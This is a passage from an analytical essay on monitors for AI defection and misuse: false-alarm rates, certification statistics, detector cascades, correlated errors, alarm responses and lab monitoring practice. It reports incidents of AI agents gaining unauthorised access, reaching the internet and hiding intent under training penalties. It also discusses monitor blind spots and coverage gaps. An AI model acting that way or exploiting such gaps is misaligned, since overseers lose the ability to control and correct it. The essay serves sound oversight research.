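Xu's version flags new mechanisms instead of high scores, so many rare but harmless mechanisms can push its false-positive rate well above 1/N. If developers can tell mechanisms apart, they can use exchangeability to estimate that rate in advance. A new clean case is equally likely to be any of the N + 1 cases, so the chance that its mechanism appears nowhere else is the expected share of those cases whose mechanism occurs only once. If a million clean cases contain 3,700 mechanisms that occur only once, the false-positive rate will be about 3,700 per million.

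Setting the threshold at the highest clean score avoids this problem but lowers recall, because the monitor then catches only defections that look stranger than every harmless case in the set. A single unusual harmless case, or a bad case included by mistake, can raise the threshold too high for any defection to reach.

The guarantee fails when new cases come from a different source, such as when users find new tasks or the developers update the model. One of the Gemini probes flagged 1.01% of ordinary short prompts but 13.55% of harmless long ones, most of them filled with computer code. For another probe, the rates were 1.12% and 82.14%. The subject of a prompt can matter as much as its length. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a misuse filter flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one standard test and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder test. Larger versions of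 the filter generally had lower rates on these questions.

A monitor therefore has a different false-positive rate for each kind of case, and its overall rate depends on the mix of cases. If a tenth of the prompts become long, the first Gemini probe's rate rises from 1.01% to about 2.3%, even with the same probe and threshold.

Operators can respond by collecting a new clean set, but the agents and their tasks must stay the same while they do. At a million actions a day, operators could collect a million cases in one day. Collecting that many at 1,000 actions a day would take nearly three years, and both the agents and their tasks would have changed by then.

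### Certifying a low rate

Operators who need a false-positive rate of 0.01% also need evidence that they have achieved it. Suppose that they run the monitor on n independent harmless cases and it raises no alarm. If the true rate were r, the probability of this would be (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of r or more with 95% confidence, they need that probability to be no more than 5%, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

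Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's false alarm rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean cases without an alarm. With one false alarm, it takes about 47,000 cases, and with two, about 63,000. A monitor whose true rate is 0.01% has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 clean cases without an alarm, while one with a true rate of 0.001% has a 74% chance.

The same formula applies to a threshold set at the highest of n clean scores. With 10,000 scores, the expected false-positive rate is 0.01%, but the true rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 0.01%. Operators need 30,000 scores to reduce that chance to 5%.

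As long as bad actions are very rare, the operators can run the monitor on ordinary traffic and investigate only the actions it flags, instead of labeling all of these cases by hand.

Even so, published tests are often too small to establish the low false-alarm rates a monitor needs. If auto mode had flagged none of Anthropic's 10,000 commands, the test could only have shown that the rate was probably below 0.03%. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.4%, or about 40 commands, so the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 0.55%. *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of its work on the misuse filter, reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase, about 19 refusals, was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to measure an increase of 0.01 percentage points, which would be half a conversation.

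Steps from the same run provide less evidence than independent cases because their errors cluster. In the worst case, 30,000 steps from 150 runs are equivalent to 150 independent tests, which could not establish a false alarm rate below 2%.

Recall is harder to certify because doing so requires real examples of bad behavior. Anthropic had only 52 commands in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and auto mode missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

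### Defection monitors and misuse filters

Fabien Roger argued in his proposal for coup probes that they could tolerate more false alarms than a misuse filter. A misuse filter needs an extremely low false-positive rate, because users would be annoyed if it flagged 1% of what a model wrote for them. A coup probe needs very high recall, which he thought justified a 1% audit rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a misuse filter with a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, a twentieth of Roger's audit rate.

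We can test this argument with the cost rule. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is misuse and that a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. The filter should then flag a request when the likelihood ratio exceeds about 10. If only one action in 10 million is a defection, a monitor can use the same threshold only if missing a defection is a million times as harmful as a false alarm. Roger's argument therefore holds when the harm from a miss grows by a larger factor than the base rate falls. That is plausible for an attempted takeover, but much less plausible for an agent that quietly does poor work.

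Misuse can be catastrophic too. The Gemini researchers list chemical, biological and nuclear attacks among the harms that misuse filters are meant to prevent, so the size of the harm can't fully explain why filters have such low alarm rates. Part of the reason must be that a filter's false alarm means refusing a user, whereas a defection monitor's false alarm may lead to an audit that causes only a short delay. If operators instead block every action the monitor flags, its false alarms will annoy users just as much.

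Roger added that misuse filters have to be fair. A filter that flags a quarter of advanced chemistry questions mostly penalises chemists. If an alarm leads only to an audit, uneven flagging mainly wastes reviewers' time, though people in some fields may wait longer for their results.

Roger's argument also depends on the AI needing only a few actions to do its damage. If it needed 100, reviewers who audited a random 1% of actions would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one of them, and if it needed 300, the chance would be 95%. The reviewers would still have to recognise the action as bad. The testers who approved dangerous commands in Claude Code were making quick decisions, whereas Roger had thorough audits in mind. Their results therefore don't refute his argument, but they suggest that a quick audit won't be enough.

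Auditing 1% of actions is practical only if the agents take few enough actions. A company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would have to audit 100 of them. At a million actions a day, it would have 10,000 to audit and would need a second automatic check to reduce that number before people reviewed them.

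## What happens after an alarm

An alarm can lead to a log entry, a second automatic check, a human review, a blocked action or a shutdown. That is roughly their order of cost, and the more a response costs, the surer operators need to be that the alarm is right. If a response costs c whether or not the alarm is right, and prevents harm H when the flagged action is bad, it is worth choosing when

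P(bad | alarm) > c / H

The costs in this table are invented, and the harm is $3 million.

| Response | Cost | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Second automatic check | $0.10 | 1 in 30 million |
| Human review | $20 | 1 in 150,000 |
| Blocked action | $100 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Shutdown of all agents for a day | $300,000 | 1 in 10 |

As with the earlier cost rule, a response that prevents only part of the harm needs a higher probability to justify it.

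### From a log entry to a shutdown

Logging an alarm requires no speed and hardly any certainty, but it only helps people find out later what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One incident happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find the transcripts until August.

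A second automatic check or a human review can prevent harm only if the action waits for the result. A short wait while another model checks the action seldom matters, but an agent waiting for a person may lose hours. The reviewer also has to decide whether unfamiliar behaviour is actually bad, which can take a long time. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of an agent that had reached an external chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped.

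Blocking has to be automatic to be fast enough. Anthropic's misuse filter, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, scores an answer as the model writes it and stops the answer after a single flag. One misleading word could therefore cut off a harmless answer. To prevent this, the researchers trained the filter's probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens. In use, the filter takes a running average, so the score has to stay high for several tokens before the filter acts.

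A shutdown can be quick once somebody orders it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A Japanese news report on the same post, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. With the external chatbot, almost all of the delay came from deciding what to do, so a faster shutdown system would have made little difference.

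Stopping can also be expensive. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access.

A shutdown can itself be dangerous, as Christiano recognised in his 2022 proposal. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database may leave neither copy usable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that AI models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models. If a monitor flagged one of those models and the company stopped every copy, the company would lose its defences just when it suspected an attack.

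The expected harm from stopping, D, belongs in the rule along with the ordinary cost:

P(bad | alarm) > (c + D) / H

If a shutdown would cause half as much harm as it would prevent when the alarm is right, operators need to be more than 50% sure that the alarm is right before shutting down. If it would cause as much harm as it would prevent, no alarm justifies a shutdown, however sure operators are. Operators can reduce the harm a shutdown causes by breaking the work into steps that can be stopped safely, and by having staff or an older model ready to take over.

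Developers may also want to retrain a model on the flagged case, as ARC suggested in 2022, but doing so can weaken the detector. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models' "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made the models hide their intent.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a monitor that uses few resources scores every action, and a checker that uses more reviews only the actions the monitor flags. In the example of the company whose agents carry out a million actions a day, one of them bad, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate raises 10,000 false alarms a day. Adding a checker that flags 1% of the harmless actions it receives and 90% of the bad ones reduces this to 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false alarms a day, but lowers recall to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

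| | False alarms a day | Recall | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 11,000 |
| Monitor alone, stricter threshold | 100 | 46% | 1 in 220 |
| Monitor and checker | 100 | 81% | 1 in 124 |

The stricter threshold is calculated on the same assumption as before, that the scores follow a bell curve. For the same number of false alarms, the cascade catches far more than the monitor alone because the checker adds new information.

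The cascade also costs much less than running the checker on everything. If the monitor costs c₁ per action, the checker costs c₂, and the monitor flags a share f of actions, the average cost per action is

c₁ + f × c₂

If the monitor sends 1% of cases to a checker that costs 100 times as much to run, the cascade costs about a fiftieth as much as running the checker on every case.

The cost of a miss determines whether the lost recall is acceptable. At $20 a review, the checker saves the company $198,000 a day. It also misses nine percentage points more of the bad actions, and at $3 million per miss, that adds an expected loss of $270,000. The company would do better to review all 10,000 alarms, as long as its reviewers stayed alert. The cascade would be cheaper if a miss cost less than $2.2 million.

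Reviewers who had to review everything probably wouldn't stay alert, since the testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. If the heavier workload makes reviewers more than 10% less likely to recognise a bad action, the cascade stops more bad actions than reviewing everything, despite its lower recall.

A capable language model isn't always a good checker. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which AI models caught about 98% of the reward hacking in agents' logs, but about three in five of their alarms were false. That share would be higher where misbehaviour is rarer.

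### When both detectors make the same mistakes

The figure of 100 false alarms assumes that the checker's errors are independent of the monitor's. If each detector, tested separately on all actions, flags 1% of the harmless ones and 90% of the bad ones, the result of combining them depends on how often both are wrong about the same action.

| Errors | False alarms a day | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 100 | 81% |
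| Coincide completely | 10,000 | 90% |
| Coincide as little as possible | 0 | 80% |

Recall stays between 80% and 90% in every case, but the number of false alarms can go back up to 10,000, which would make the checker useless.

Partial overlap is more likely, because some harmless actions look suspicious to any detector. Suppose 10,000 of the company's harmless actions each day involve passwords or security settings. The monitor flags 9,000 of these and 1,000 of the rest. The checker flags half of the security-related actions and 0.5% of the others, so its overall false-positive rate is still about 1%. But most of the cases it receives are security-related, so it passes on about 4,500 false alarms a day instead of the 100 that a 1% rate would suggest. To predict a cascade's false alarms, operators have to test the checker on harmless actions that the monitor has flagged, because a test on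 a random sample of harmless actions would give a much lower false-positive rate.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives figures for a probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to look for cyberattack requests. Both had trouble with the same kinds of harmless prompt.

| Harmless test prompts | Flagged by the probe | Flagged by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
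| Very long prompts | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Cybersecurity questions | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Cybersecurity conversations | 11.48% | 19.67% |

On cybersecurity questions, Flash would clear about 86% of the probe's false alarms, assuming Flash and the probe make unrelated errors within that category. Someone who had tested Flash only on ordinary prompts would expect it to clear 99.7%.

Cases that both monitors miss matter more when operators run the two side by side and respond to an alarm from either. If each monitor misses 10% of bad cases, the pair misses 1% when their misses are independent and 10% when they always miss the same cases.

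Detectors are likely to make the same mistakes if they read the same text or learned from the same examples. In the *Constitutional Classifiers++* experiments, a probe and a language model ranked a set of misuse attempts less similarly than two language models did, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a language model also improved detection more than combining the two language models, presumably because the probe uses activations that the language models don't have access to. The comparison used misuse attempts, so it provides evidence about shared misses but little about shared false alarms.

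### Production systems for catching misuse

Anthropic has tested a cascade on real traffic. A probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a version of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, trained as a classifier, scores the exchange too. The final score is

0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (classifier's score)

Anthropic ran this system on production traffic throughout December 2025 as a "shadow deployment", which records what a filter would do without letting it refuse anyone. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Even if every refusal was a mistake, the cascade cleared about 99% of the harmless exchanges that the probe had escalated, much like the checker in the invented example. Related errors between the probe and the classifier therefore did not prevent the cascade from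 removing most of the probe's false alarms. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so the rate of false alarms may have been lower.

The probe accounts for most of the compute savings. An earlier version of the cascade screened every exchange with a small language model, which took about a third of the classifier's compute, and escalated roughly 10%. Each exchange therefore took 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 of the compute the classifier would have used alone, and the screening model accounted for 77% of that. A probe needs almost no computation of its own. The researchers estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small language model with four billion parameters takes about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

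When a probe did the screening, the system used about an eighth as much compute as the earlier cascade and about a fortieth as much as a single classifier that read every exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's original filter, from 2025, added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

Google DeepMind's cascade has two thresholds, and the language model sees only the prompts whose scores fall between them. Prompts below that range pass, and the probe flags those above it without consulting the language model. With about 8% of prompts going to a language model, the cascade had a lower weighted error than the probe or the language model alone. A cheaper setting, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, still beat Flash. Beyond the best setting, sending more prompts to the language model made the results worse. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the exact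 ranking of these options is uncertain.

This research informed probes that Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini. The paper gives error rates only for test sets, so it doesn't establish how often the deployed probes raise false alarms.

Both systems are designed to detect people misusing a model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a review of new research, points out that neither addresses misalignment. The compute savings should carry over to a defection monitor, because a probe takes little compute whatever concept it detects. Anthropic's result is good evidence that a checker can remove nearly all of a probe's false alarms on real traffic.

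The error rates don't carry over to monitors for defection. Both companies could measure how many harmful requests their systems missed because people can write such requests, but nobody has a comparable collection of defections to test a monitor on. The Gemini probes also take only the user's prompt as input, and that prompt may be harmless when a model defects. A defection monitor has to check what the model writes and does, as Anthropic's system does for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

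An alarm rate that is low for a chatbot can be high for an agent, whose tasks may take hundreds of steps. With a false alarm rate of 0.05% per action, nearly 10% of harmless 200-step runs would include at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

### How laboratories monitor their own agents

OpenAI uses a cascade to look for misbehaviour by its own models. According to the company's August 2026 description, probes run on every token the models write, and they send possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute. The investigators examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

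The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

This rule makes stopping the default, so the agent no longer keeps running when a review is undecided. It would have ended the run in the external chatbot case about two hours sooner. But every false alarm that the teams can't quickly explain will also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the compute that the monitored models use, but the August post gives no alarm rate, so outsiders can't work out from it how often the teams are paged or how many pauses are unnecessary. The best public indication is still the count of alerts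 on OpenAI staff's coding agents, which came from a different version of the company's monitoring.

According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), by October the system had four automated layers before people respond: probes, a model that reviews what they flag, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. Each layer reduces false alarms but can also dismiss real ones. If each layer forwarded 90% of the bad cases it received, and the layers' errors were unrelated, only 66% of bad cases would reach a person.

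Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates after-the-fact monitoring from measures that can stop an action, such as reviews of code changes, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach) and blocking classifiers. It also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. This second distinction matters when choosing a response, because operators can still repair a reversible harm if they discover it the next day.

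After the four incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is evidence of good recall, but weak evidence because it rests on only four cases.

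In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

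The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. METR states that the company removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change.

Even a good monitor can't flag activity it doesn't cover. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out the group that contained the January incident. Until August, OpenAI mainly monitored the uses it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. If a cascade with 81% recall covers 80% of an organisation's agents, and defections are equally likely everywhere, it will catch about 65% of them. The figure might be lower if a model could tell where it was unmonitored.

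monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test claims like these. The evaluators would check whether monitors cover every internal use, whether they would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and whether the monitors can themselves be trusted. The last question arises because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, which may also lead a monitor to share the blind spots of the model it is watching. OpenAI has agreed to a first pilot.

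Alarms may also come to influence training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and its guidelines include investigating misalignment incidents. A runtime alarm could then become evidence in deciding whether to continue training the model.
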